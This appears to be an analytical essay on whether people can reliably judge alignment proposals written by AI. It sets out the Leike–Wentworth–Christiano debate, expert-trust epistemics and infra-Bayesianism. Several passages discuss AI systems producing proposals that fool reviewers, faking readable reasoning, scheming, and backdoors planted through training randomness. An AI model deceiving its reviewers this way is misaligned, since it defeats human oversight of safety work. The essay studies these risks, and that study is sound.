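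Somebody has to pick the best proposal, so the plan assumes that people can recognise a good one, perhaps with help from AI systems they trust. If they can, Leike thinks existing methods such as training on human feedback might be enough to build the research system. If they can't, he argues, human researchers have the same problem, because someone who found a real solution couldn't convince anybody to adopt it.

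A commenter on the essay had the opposite worry, that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily, so reviewers would accept bad proposals as well. Both worries are about reviewers who can't tell sound proposals from unsound ones. They differ only over whether those reviewers would accept too few proposals or too many.

The assumption has become more important since then. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that automating safety research was the main plan of many AI companies.

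### Where checking is easier

Leike calls his assumption "evaluation is easier than generation". He gives several examples in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022. A football crowd can tell who is winning, though few spectators could play at that level. Shoppers compare phones they couldn't build, and employers appraise their staff in a fraction of the time the work took. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives similar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, such as sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check.

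Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept 77% of the time. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5%, of them. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistake. Leike claims only that the example works for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

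Leike also lists exceptions, where checking is harder. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given signature is yours. Supplement makers can sell pills without the advertised ingredients because buyers don't have the lab equipment to test them. His most worrying exception is that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden flaw in it. A reviewer who doesn't know about this trick would approve the training code. He thinks that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it.

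John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and the main critic of Leike's assumption, thinks such lists are misleading because people draw their examples from tasks that are easy to check. Leike had cited the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is a poor guide to problems in general because it is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

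A commenter replied that the person who commissions the work can refuse the difficult cases. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. You can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler. Similarly, someone who gets a baffling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops.

The reply shows that how hard something is to check depends partly on what its author has to provide. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers and very hard to recognise that a number is such a product, but anyone with a computer can confirm it if given the two primes. An evaluator could likewise reject every alignment proposal that comes without enough support for it to be checked. This works only if sound proposals can come with that support, and nobody knows whether proposals for very capable systems can.

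### Selecting for appearance

Wentworth's main objection in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* is an application of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The objection has four steps:

1. The developers train the AI to produce proposals that human reviewers approve, or pick out the proposals that reviewers like best.
2. Reviewers approve some unsound proposals.
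3. An unsound proposal that fools the reviewers earns as much reward as a sound one.
4. Proposals that fool the reviewers are easier to find than sound ones, so the AI will mostly produce those.

Paul Christiano, who argued the other side, disputed the fourth step. He said that how much Goodhart's law spoils results depends on the field, and that nobody had shown it would spoil alignment research. He also thought Wentworth was conflating two problems. People who invoke Goodhart's law in AI usually have in mind a system for which tampering with its reward is easier than doing a hard task, which has little to do with whether reviewers can judge alignment research.

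Another commenter pointed out that the first step is optional. Developers could train a model to imitate existing alignment research without rewarding it for approval. Such a model would have no more incentive to fool reviewers than the people it imitates, though it might still acquire goals of its own. The commenter thought imitation alone could speed up research substantially. But if human reviewers picked the best of a million imitations, they would again be selecting for work that looks good to them.

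### Counting the proposals

One commenter tried to say exactly how much is missing when a system selects only for appearance. Consider every string of 10,000 bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer might store a short document. There are 2^10,000 of them. Suppose that 2^1,000 are coherent English, that 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those promising proposals would really work. The chance that a randomly chosen promising proposal works is then

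2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100,

or about 1 in 10^30.

Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Getting from all possible strings to the proposals that look promising takes 9,800 bits, and getting from those to the sound ones takes another 100. Selecting further for appearance can't provide the last 100 bits, because all the remaining candidates already look promising. The commenter thought it plausible that developers could get those bits some other way.

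Someone asked whether these proposals would still look promising after a top researcher had studied one for a week. A follow-up comment suggested that the number would fall as the review got longer, and offered some made-up figures:

| Review | Proposals that pass | Further bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check during training | 2^300 | 200 |
| Christiano thinks for a day | 2^250 | 150 |
| Christiano thinks for a month | 2^200 | 100 |
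| Christiano thinks for five years | 2^150 | 50 |

Even in the last row, a random proposal that passes has about a 1 in 10^15 chance of working. Wentworth gave a more general version of the argument, without numbers. A proposal that both looks good and is good has to meet one more complicated condition than one that only looks good, and in a huge space of possible documents, each such condition exponentially reduces the number that qualify.

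Christiano answered that the same counting argument applies to human authors. If it settled the matter, almost everything people write that looks like good alignment research would be persuasive and wrong, which he considered only partly true. He also objected that the argument's conclusion hardly depends on how good the reviewers are until they are close to perfect, when whether people can delegate research safely ought to depend on that a great deal. He suggested imagining that the work had gone to sociopathic humans. They would obviously find it easier to fool the reviewers than to do good work if the review was short, but he thought good work would rapidly become the easier option if the review was long and critics who knew as much as they did were looking for holes.

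Wentworth replied that the count leaves out human authors' ability to observe their own reasoning and trust a proposal because of how they arrived at it. Some can also show this reasoning to others, and for a human, faking a train of thought is harder than faking a conclusion. An AI might think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a readable train of thought than to actually reason that way. Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but that probably nobody selected them for looking secure while being insecure.

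These replies explain where the missing bits usually come from. Suppose one in ten of an honest expert's promising proposals is sound. Compared with a random choice among promising proposals, the expert's skill and honesty have supplied about 97 of the 100 bits, and reviewers have to find only the last 3 or so. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on the author's efforts to be right. They can't assume that an AI rewarded for approval will make those efforts, though the count doesn't show that fewer than one in ten of its promising proposals would be sound.

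### Is alignment like mathematics?

Christiano's best examples of checking being easier than inventing come from technical fields. In mathematics, recognising a solution is far easier than finding one, and he sees massive gaps of the same kind in physics and computer science, even where nobody has stated the problem formally. In other fields, everything rests on complicated judgements, and checking isn't much easier than inventing. He places alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Carlsmith draws a similar line between experimental and conceptual research, and hopes that automating the kinds of research people can check will help them automate the rest safely.

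Wentworth agreed that the difficulty of checking varies between fields. He thought it was easier in mathematics, physics and computer science because people have found very robust formulations of the concepts they care about in those fields. For example, mathematicians have an exact definition of a prime number, so nobody can pass off 91 as prime by presenting it well. Checking is harder in the parts of physics that lack such formulations. Alignment has no comparable definition of "pursuing the goals its users intended". Wentworth thinks the purpose of foundational research on agency, the theory of what goals and agents are, is to find such definitions.

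Christiano replied that people can recognise a robust definition much more easily than they can come up with one. An AI might therefore help with the work that Wentworth thinks has to come first. Christiano added that showing that recognition isn't trivial doesn't show that it is as hard as generation.

At this point Christiano and Wentworth were partly arguing about different claims. Christiano claims that checking takes less effort than inventing, while Wentworth is more worried about whether people can check reliably enough. Both can be right. If an idea took a century to find and a year to check, the reviewers had a much easier job than the inventors, but they might still have got it wrong. A developer can use the comparison to judge whether AI labour would save effort, but needs to know the reviewers' error rate to judge whether it is safe to rely on the result.

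Coding was an early success for delegation to AI, so software has since provided a rough test. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on training coding agents, concludes that verifying the agents' solutions has become harder than producing them. This is partly because people never fully specify what they want, and partly because training widens the gap between what they want and what the automated checks measure. The finding supports Wentworth's worry about optimisation, but it concerns the checks used in training, and careful human review might do better.

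### How much of a cipher is learning what a secure cipher is?

The commenter who thought people are too easily convinced pointed to philosophy and cryptography, whose histories are full of arguments that looked good but had hidden flaws. The commenter added that formalising an argument doesn't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones they care about. Even if people learn to distrust their intuitions and keep looking for flaws, it is unclear how they would know when it is safe to stop and run the system.

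Another participant found it obvious that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than designing one. The same goes for recognising an attack on a cryptosystem, or a good argument that a formal definition of security is inadequate. People make mistakes in all of these tasks, but recognition is still easier than invention.

The sceptic answered with the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used all over the world. Before anyone could design it, cryptographers had to learn what a secure cipher must resist, including differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. The sceptic guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took about 10% as much effort as acquiring it. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure, so in a sense people still don't know how to recognise a secure cipher. If they ever learn, finding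 one might be trivial compared with the work that came before.

The two sides were counting different kinds of work. Once cryptographers know the attacks, checking one more cipher may well take less effort than designing it, but learning the attacks took most of the effort. The commenter guessed that if this learning took 100 units of effort, designing AES took 10. By that estimate, a machine that did all the designing would have saved only 10 of 110 units, or 9%. In alignment, most of the learning has yet to be done.

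But a machine might also help with the learning. If it proposes a new kind of attack, people can test it, and each attack that works teaches them something about what to look for. The optimistic participant also argued that many of the failures in cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have looked for something better if labour had been as cheap as AI might make it.

The sceptic granted some of this but maintained that cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy is the better comparison. That seems right in at least one respect. People trust AES largely because cryptographers have been attacking it since before it became a standard in 2001, and those attacks have failed. Nobody can collect a similar record for a plan for a system that doesn't exist yet.

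### Accepting no bad proposals, or catching more flaws

In the same discussion, Leike separated a strong version of his assumption from a weak one. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If this is true, training on human feedback should in principle be enough to produce an AI that does useful alignment research. Leike thought it was probably false, though he wasn't certain it would be false for the first systems able to do such research.

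The phrase "or at least" allows for reviewers who miss many good proposals. Suppose an AI writes 1,000,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are sound, and cautious reviewers accept only 10 of the sound ones and none of the unsound ones. The developers then have 10 proposals that would work. If they want more, they can pay for the computing power to generate another million.

Other reviewers recognise all 1,000 sound proposals but also accept 1% of the unsound ones, which is 9,990 mistakes. Only 9% of the proposals they accept would work. Generating another million doesn't help, because the new batch contains sound and unsound proposals in the same proportions. To raise that share to about 91%, the reviewers would have to cut their false acceptances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. And if the AI is learning from their decisions, it will get better at producing unsound proposals that pass. This is why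 Leike says that accepting bad proposals matters much more than missing good ones.

The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at generating them. An assistant might point out flaws that people couldn't find by themselves. Leike was fairly optimistic that this would let people supervise research beyond their own ability.

The comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* use computer code to examine whether checking is easier than inventing. Establishing that a program is secure can be extremely hard, because an attacker can hide a security hole in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But once someone points to a hole, others can usually confirm it quickly. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. A commenter who had looked at results from the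 contest said that even laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when somebody explained them.

Wentworth objected that if there were flaws people couldn't recognise even after an explanation, they would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence of such flaws, since juries are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. The commenter replied that people can look for such flaws where the truth can be established. If a programmer claims to have found a security hole and nobody follows the explanation, the programmer can prove it by breaking into the system. This is a good answer for software, but a critic of an alignment proposal often has no comparable way to prove that a flaw is real.

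Another reader pointed out that people could confirm every flaw an assistant reports and still not know whether there are others. So the weak claim is enough for improving proposals and rejecting some of them, but a developer who wants to release a powerful system needs something closer to the strong claim.

### Buying work that you can't judge

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023) looks at the same problem from the buyer's side. It opens with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green or transparent ink. The clients know too little about lines to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks roughly this happens by default when people try to buy intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. They misunderstand what the expert tells them, can't tell a good expert from a bad one,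 and don't find out that anything has gone wrong.

Jonathan Paulson objected that this argument proves far too much. Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone by himself, nor could Boeing's chief executive design a modern airliner, but both products work. Most white-collar jobs consist of delegated intellectual work.

Wentworth answered that delegation mostly succeeds when the buyer could have done any individual part of the work, or when the product is so standardised that it needs little new thought. In other cases, he said, the real aim is only to keep up appearances. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done basically any part of the iPhone's design, and that Boeing, which has nobody like that, makes planes that are far from the best possible. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple customer-tracking app and got a slow, buggy mess.

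Wentworth's examples don't support him as well as he suggests. As Simon Fischer pointed out, the uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy without knowing how to program. Wentworth replied that the uncle couldn't identify a competent developer before paying for a whole app, and couldn't afford to keep trying. That is a problem of cost, and it would be smaller for a company that can ask an AI for a thousand attempts. And if Boeing's planes are merely worse than they could be, delegation has still produced a great deal of value. With alignment, though, a company that accepts a bad proposal may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

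A commenter called DirectedEvolution offered a better explanation of why the phones and planes work. Apollo 11 was extremely hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. The mRNA covid vaccines were hard to invent, but an ordinary clinical trial showed that they worked. Louis XV of France had enough money and status to reward whoever produced a smallpox vaccine, but in his day there was no standard way to test medicines. On this account, a buyer doesn't need expert knowledge as long as the product can pass a test the buyer understands.

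DirectedEvolution and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes both repeated Leike's point that people who can't recognise a good solution are no better off leaving the research to humans.

Wentworth answered that people get better at evaluating alignment research by doing it, and that those who want to hand the problem to an AI are usually trying to avoid its hardest parts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said this didn't describe him. He wants people to do alignment research now, partly so that they will be better able to automate it later. Christiano had said much the same in 2022. He considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing it directly, and he expected people who were good at alignment to have a better idea of what to look for in a machine's work.

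## Relying on people who understand the proposal

An official who can't judge a proposal can ask somebody who can. But alignment researchers disagree, so the official has to choose which of them to believe. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He listed five sources of such evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, outside appraisals such as credentials, evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

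### What a novice can find out

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing her expertise, because a claim can be beyond them at one time and obvious to them later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can conclude that she knows something they don't. They can then extend some trust to people she trains or recommends.

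Nobody has yet applied an alignment proposal to a system far beyond human judgement and seen how it turned out, so we can't check experts' judgements of such proposals against results. Researchers do have other records, such as forecasts about AI that have come due, theorems that colleagues have checked, and flaws they predicted in current models before anyone found them. These are worth looking at, but someone can be good at forecasting and bad at judging designs. The lack of results also weakens recommendations. People trust a medical degree partly because they can see that the treatments doctors learn tend to work, but there are no similar results to show that anyone is a good judge of plans for superintelligence.

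Novices can also watch experts argue. If one expert answers every point and the other never rebuts those answers, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first knows more, even when the listener can't assess the answers. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs, because well-coached witnesses have them too. In the exchange between Christiano and Wentworth about checking alignment research, each answered most of the other's main points. That suggests both are competent, but a novice still can't tell from it who is right. The test also requires a second expert, and there may not be one if almost nobody has learned the theory.

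Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company's staff have a similar interest in finding its safety plan adequate. But a researcher who has spent years on a theory wants it to matter, and an organisation that raises money by warning about AI has some reason to find other people's plans inadequate. An evaluator who discounts everyone with an interest may have nobody left to ask. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because asking more of its members doesn't help.

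### When a second opinion adds nothing

The number of experts who support a proposal can be a poor measure of the evidence for it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are right exactly as often as the guru, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion.

Let S mean that the proposal is sound, and let X and Y mean that two experts endorse it. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

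P(X and Y | S) / P(X and Y | not S) = [P(X | S) / P(X | not S)] × [P(Y | X, S) / P(Y | X, not S)].

The last factor measures the evidence the second expert adds. It equals 1 whenever Y is equally likely to agree with X's endorsement whether the proposal is sound or unsound, even if Y agrees only 40% of the time. Suppose each expert endorses 80% of sound proposals and 40% of unsound ones, and the proposal starts with a 10% chance of being sound. One endorsement raises this to 18%. A second raises it to 31% if the two experts' errors are independent, but leaves it at 18% if the second expert just follows the first.

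Goldman regards credentials as agreement by whoever awarded them, so they have the same weakness. Support from colleagues also has it in a small field like alignment, where many researchers read the same forums, trained under one another and passed through the same few organisations. The pool of theorists is especially small, and MIRI, where much of the early theory began, said in 2024 that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. Agreement among copies of one AI model would have this weakness to an even greater degree.

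Someone's support for a theory can still be evidence even if they learned the theory from its author. Goldman says a second expert can listen to the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree after answering them. So an evaluator could ask supporters which objections they investigated and what would have changed their minds.

### A theory that few people can judge

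Infra-Bayesianism shows how hard it can be to find someone who understands a proposal. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel and explained it to Daniel Filan (2021) on AXRP, his podcast about AI risk research.

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen. If one of them is exactly right, the agent's predictions will provably converge on the truth. But they are all likely to be wrong, because the world is more complicated than any model the agent could run. The world also contains the agent, which can't hold a perfect model of itself. If no hypothesis is true, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent can become very confident of something false. Kosoy calls this the problem of non-realizability.

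In the simplest version of her theory, a hypothesis is a whole set of probability distributions. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For a single event, the agent might say only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45. It then judges each action by its worst expected result anywhere in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest:

choose a to maximise min over P in C of E_P[U(a)],

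where C is the set and U(a) is the payoff from action a.

Suppose the agent can take a sure payment of 1 or accept a bet that pays 10 if an event happens and costs 4 if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the bet is worth 14p − 4 on average, which is 0.2 when p is 0.3 and 2.3 when p is 0.45. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.375, would value the bet at 1.25 and accept it. The infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at its worst case, 0.2, and takes the payment.

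This caution lets an agent use what it knows about part of the world without pretending to know the rest. In an example of Kosoy's, the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and one hypothesis is that every odd-numbered digit is zero. The hypothesis's set includes every way the even-numbered digits could behave. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would have definite probabilities for the even digits too. Suppose someone offers bets that win 2 if the next even digit is zero and lose 1 if it is one. A Bayesian who gives zero a 50% chance will accept. If the person offering the bets can predict the agent and makes the digit a one whenever the agent is about to accept, the Bayesian will lose every bet it takes. The infra-Bayesian agent declines these bets because in the worst case it would lose 1, but it still bets on the odd digits.

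An infra-Bayesian agent has many such hypotheses and learns which of them hold. Roughly, if the real world fits one of its sets, the agent will, under suitable conditions, do at least as well in the long run as that set's worst case allows. Kosoy says the theory also handles a large class of puzzles that standard decision theories fail on, in which somebody predicts the agent's choice in advance.

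Most readers could follow the example of the bet, but they couldn't evaluate the theory. If an agent simply updates every distribution in its set as evidence arrives, it can reject plans it was right to make earlier. Kosoy and Appel replaced the sets with more general mathematical objects to fix this, and an evaluator has to judge those objects and the theorems about them.

### How people received it

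Kosoy wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to think a good theory of rational agents was a long way off, whereas she had "a concrete pathway towards constructing it". In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong asked Yudkowsky whether he understood her theory, infra-Bayesianism, well enough to have an opinion. The commenter would have liked to assess her claim directly, but said that very few people could, so the theory had received little discussion, though those who did discuss it seemed reasonably impressed.

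This is Goldman's problem of a novice facing two experts, and the commenter dealt with it by asking one expert to assess the other. Yudkowsky had often said that he found other people's work unpromising. The commenter realised that this would count against infra-Bayesianism only if Yudkowsky had looked at it closely.

A fair number of people had at least looked at the theory. The LessWrong topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* lists 62 comments on the August 2020 introduction. It also lists a March 2022 advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory.

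More outsiders can now judge the mathematics. Kosoy became a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and describes her doctoral and alignment research as the same work. *New Paper* (2025) announced work by Appel and Kosoy that extends a leading theory of how fast an agent can learn to make good decisions. The paper's official title uses the mainstream word "robust" instead of "infra-Bayesian", and its bounds are slightly looser than the original theory's. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists a talk by Kosoy called "Ambiguous Online Learning". Newcomers can also read rewritten introductions, such as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

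The conference talk is probably the best of this evidence for a novice, because specialists with no stake in Kosoy's alignment programme thought the work good enough to present. But they were judging it as learning theory, and they could accept every theorem without having any view on whether infra-Bayesianism will help to align an AI. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy sets a much higher standard for knowing that her own AI was aligned. She would want a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with its modelling assumptions supported by computational experiments and by other sciences such as physics and evolutionary biology. So the standing of infra-Bayesianism as mathematics has clearly improved since 2022, but its value as an alignment proposal is still mostly a matter of expert opinion.

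### Who spends months learning a theory

Infra-Bayesianism made a good impression on those who discussed it, but this is weak evidence in its favor because they weren't a random sample. Learning a difficult theory can take months. People who doubt it after reading a summary seldom make the effort, so those who finish mostly liked it from the start.

Suppose 1,000 researchers read a summary of a theory. Whether or not the theory is sound, 100 of them like it and 900 doubt it. Then 40 of those who like it and 10 of the doubters learn it properly. Among those who learn it, 90% of the early fans and 50% of the early doubters end up impressed if the theory is sound, compared with 70% and 10% if it is unsound.

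| | Early fans impressed | Early doubters impressed | All readers impressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory is sound | 36 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Theory is unsound | 28 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Most of these readers come away impressed whether or not the theory is sound. If the theory had a 10% chance of being sound, hearing that one of them was impressed should raise that chance to only about 14%. If someone had instead picked a researcher at random from the 1,000 and paid them to learn the theory, a favourable verdict would raise it to 27%. An early doubter's conversion would raise it to 36%, because doubters are much harder to impress when the theory is wrong. The figures are invented, but they suggest asking supporters what they first thought of the theory, and that a funder who wants to know whether a theory is any good should pay a few competent sceptics to study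 it.

Some people are enthusiastic about a theory they haven't learned. In the comments on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, one reader recommends infra-Bayesianism as "very relevant" but admits to not having spent much time with it. An evaluator who counted this as an expert's recommendation would be double-counting an opinion the reader got from someone else.

New readers can also be a selected group. In 2025 Kosoy asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme on her research agenda, and in January 2026 she invited people to apply. This is a sensible way to help more people understand the theory, and Goldman would count training by a proven expert in a student's favour. But applicants probably already think the theory is promising, and they learn its strengths and weaknesses from its author.

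### Obscurity and reputation

Readers can also overrate a text because they worked hard to understand it. The philosopher Gerry Cohen read a great deal of French Marxist theory in his twenties and struggled to find meaning in it. He later said that when he did find some, he gave the ideas more credit than they deserved because of the effort. Someone who has spent three months on a proposal could easily overrate it for the same reason.

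The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls a related mistake the guru effect. Readers who already regard an author as wise take a passage they can't understand as a sign of depth. If a stranger had written it, they might have concluded that it meant nothing. A study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries found something similar with statements from an online generator of New Age nonsense. Participants found the statements more credible when the researchers attributed them to a scientist rather than a spiritual leader, and this tended to be true even of religious participants. The study used short, empty sentences, so it is weak evidence of how specialists read technical work, but it suggests that officials should be careful with a baffling proposal from a famous laboratory.

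The philosopher Neil Levy thinks it is often reasonable to let an author's standing affect how one reads. In his work on peer review, he argues that a paper's quality depends partly on its context, including who wrote it, where it appeared and what others have said about it. These things affect how charitable readers are. When a charitable reader finds a gap in an argument, she assumes the author could fill it and tries to fill it herself, whereas an uncharitable reader assumes the author was confused. Small differences in charity can decide whether a reviewer rejects a paper or asks for revisions.

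Levy uses this to answer a common criticism of peer review. Published papers don't do especially well when someone resubmits them to journals with cosmetic changes, and critics conclude that reviewers can't recognise quality. Levy replies that knowing a paper has been published gives readers a reason to read it charitably, which they lack when it arrives as a new submission. He accepts that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary, but doesn't accept that journals do a bad job of choosing excellent papers.

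Levy adds that context probably matters somewhat less for formal and deductive arguments. It should therefore matter most for informal alignment proposals, whose readers have to supply many missing steps. Reading these proposals charitably can be reasonable and still lead to double counting. If a reader fills the gaps because the author is famous and then reports that the argument is strong, her report partly reflects the author's reputation. Someone who has already taken that reputation into account would count it twice by treating her report as new evidence. Hiding the author's name from some reviewers would show how much of the approval depends on it.

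Charity towards famous authors also disadvantages unknown ones. Suppose established researchers write 50 proposals, of which 3 are sound, and unknown authors write 1,000, of which 6 are sound. An established author's proposal is then ten times as likely to be sound as an unknown author's, so an evaluator who ignores unknown authors will seem right nearly every time, but she will miss 6 of the 9 sound proposals. Reading all the unknown authors' proposals properly would take 20 times as long as reading the established authors' work. A quick screening that kept 5 of the 6 sound ones and a tenth of the rest would leave about 104 to read. Roughly 5% of those would be sound, close to the 6% among established authors.

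Hard proposals are the most difficult to screen quickly, and unknown authors can't count on a second reading. Kosoy advises writers to assume that most readers will skim, and to put the conclusions first. Relying on credentials is also risky. Kosoy had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and had moved into alignment only about five years before Filan interviewed her, so an evaluator who read only established academics would have passed over her work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020.

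### How far to trust a prominent researcher

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel criticized how much weight people in the effective altruism movement gave to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He acknowledged good reasons to give them extra weight, since Yudkowsky had perhaps thought about the subject longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he also listed predictions from different stages of Yudkowsky's career that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone, probably within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than those of other established alignment researchers.

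The choice of examples was a weakness. Garfinkel had picked the ones that came to mind and described them as cherry-picked. After the discussion he conceded that he should have explained this selection better and hadn't done enough to support his central claim, and he said he might drop one example. A list of someone's mistakes is weak evidence unless we know how it was compiled, and the same problem arises with the readers of a difficult theory. Garfinkel still thought that the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public.

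Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that working on new questions leads to a mixed record. He argued that people with cleaner records have often avoided large claims, so counting errors favors those who say little. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and for that purpose he would follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views over almost anyone else's. He also noted that many people had moved towards those views over the previous decade. By Goldman's reasoning, that shift is good evidence only to the extent that those people reached the views independently.

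Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having probabilities that others should trust. His example was the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously, who isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to a theory, or may have reached it first by going further than the evidence supported.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, argued that exact probabilities matter a great deal to people making decisions. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then work to prevent a pandemic from ending humanity matters in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. Ngo replied that people should work out what to do under each coherent view of the world and then find a compromise between the resulting recommendations, which often don't depend much on the exact probabilities.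 Someone who gave nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within ten years would probably recommend working on it, and so would someone who gave it 90%. Shah answered that the weight given to each view still matters, because cutting the weight of one adviser's view from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

Which of them is right depends on what the evaluator has to decide. Someone choosing which difficult proposals to read, or dividing research money among many of them, can follow Ngo's suggestion and favour authors who have had important ideas before, even if those authors are overconfident. But an official who will approve a system only if its alignment proposal has at least a 90% chance of being sound needs an accurate probability. If an adviser says 95% when the true probability is 60%, the official would approve the system, however original the adviser's earlier work was.

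## Finding flaws without understanding the whole design

An official who doesn't trust an adviser's 95% estimate can look for a flaw in the proposal instead, which takes less expertise than judging the whole design. If a premise the proposal depends on is false, the proposal fails, however good the rest is. For example, a critic could defeat the plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next by showing that the first system was scheming, even without knowing how later systems were supposed to run their experiments. The plan's supporters would have to establish every premise it depends on to show that it works.

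A flaw isn't always fatal, because the author may be able to repair the proposal, or it might succeed for a reason the author's argument leaves out. If a critic looks for flaws and finds none, how much that counts in the proposal's favour depends on how good the search was.

### What a failed search is worth

The earlier calculation about reviewers who find nothing wrong has a general form. Let p be the probability that a proposal is sound before the search, and d the chance that the search would catch a flaw if there were one. Assume for now that the critic never reports a flaw in a sound proposal. All the sound proposals then survive, along with a fraction 1 − d of the unsound ones, so the probability that a survivor is sound is

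p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose the probability p that a proposal is sound is 20% before a search for flaws. If the search finds none, p rises to 33% when the search had a 50% chance of detecting a flaw if there was one (d = 0.5), and to 83% when d is 0.95. Most of the gain comes as d approaches 1, so a search that would catch half of all flaws is worth much less than half as much as a nearly complete one.

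A second critic with the same 50% catch rate raises the probability to 50% if the two searches are independent, so giving the second critic a different method is better than repeating the first search.

Critics rarely know how likely they are to find a flaw when there is one. A colleague can estimate this by planting flaws in some proposals and counting how many the critic finds. The estimate will be too high if planted flaws are easier to spot than natural ones, but it is better than the critic's impression of how thorough they were.

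Critics also report flaws that don't exist, so an evaluator learns much more from a critic who demonstrates a flaw, for example with a calculation anyone can repeat, than from one who only asserts it.

### Asking where the plan meets a known obstacle

A critic can start with a problem that any successful plan would have to overcome, and ask which part of this plan overcomes it. Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, did this in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He was most concerned that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations much better than the goals its training was meant to instil. He often compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Soares went through several researchers' plans and argued that most didn't address this problem.

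One of the plans was Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, or how an AI should extend a concept beyond the examples it learned from. Suppose every smiling face in the training data has the word "happy" written on it. A system could learn to recognise smiles or to read the word, and the data won't show which one people meant. Soares summarised the plan as getting the AI to ask for labels on ambiguous data. The plan looks weak against his obstacle because, although the system would learn from the labels what people meant, a much more capable system might understand this perfectly and still pursue something else.

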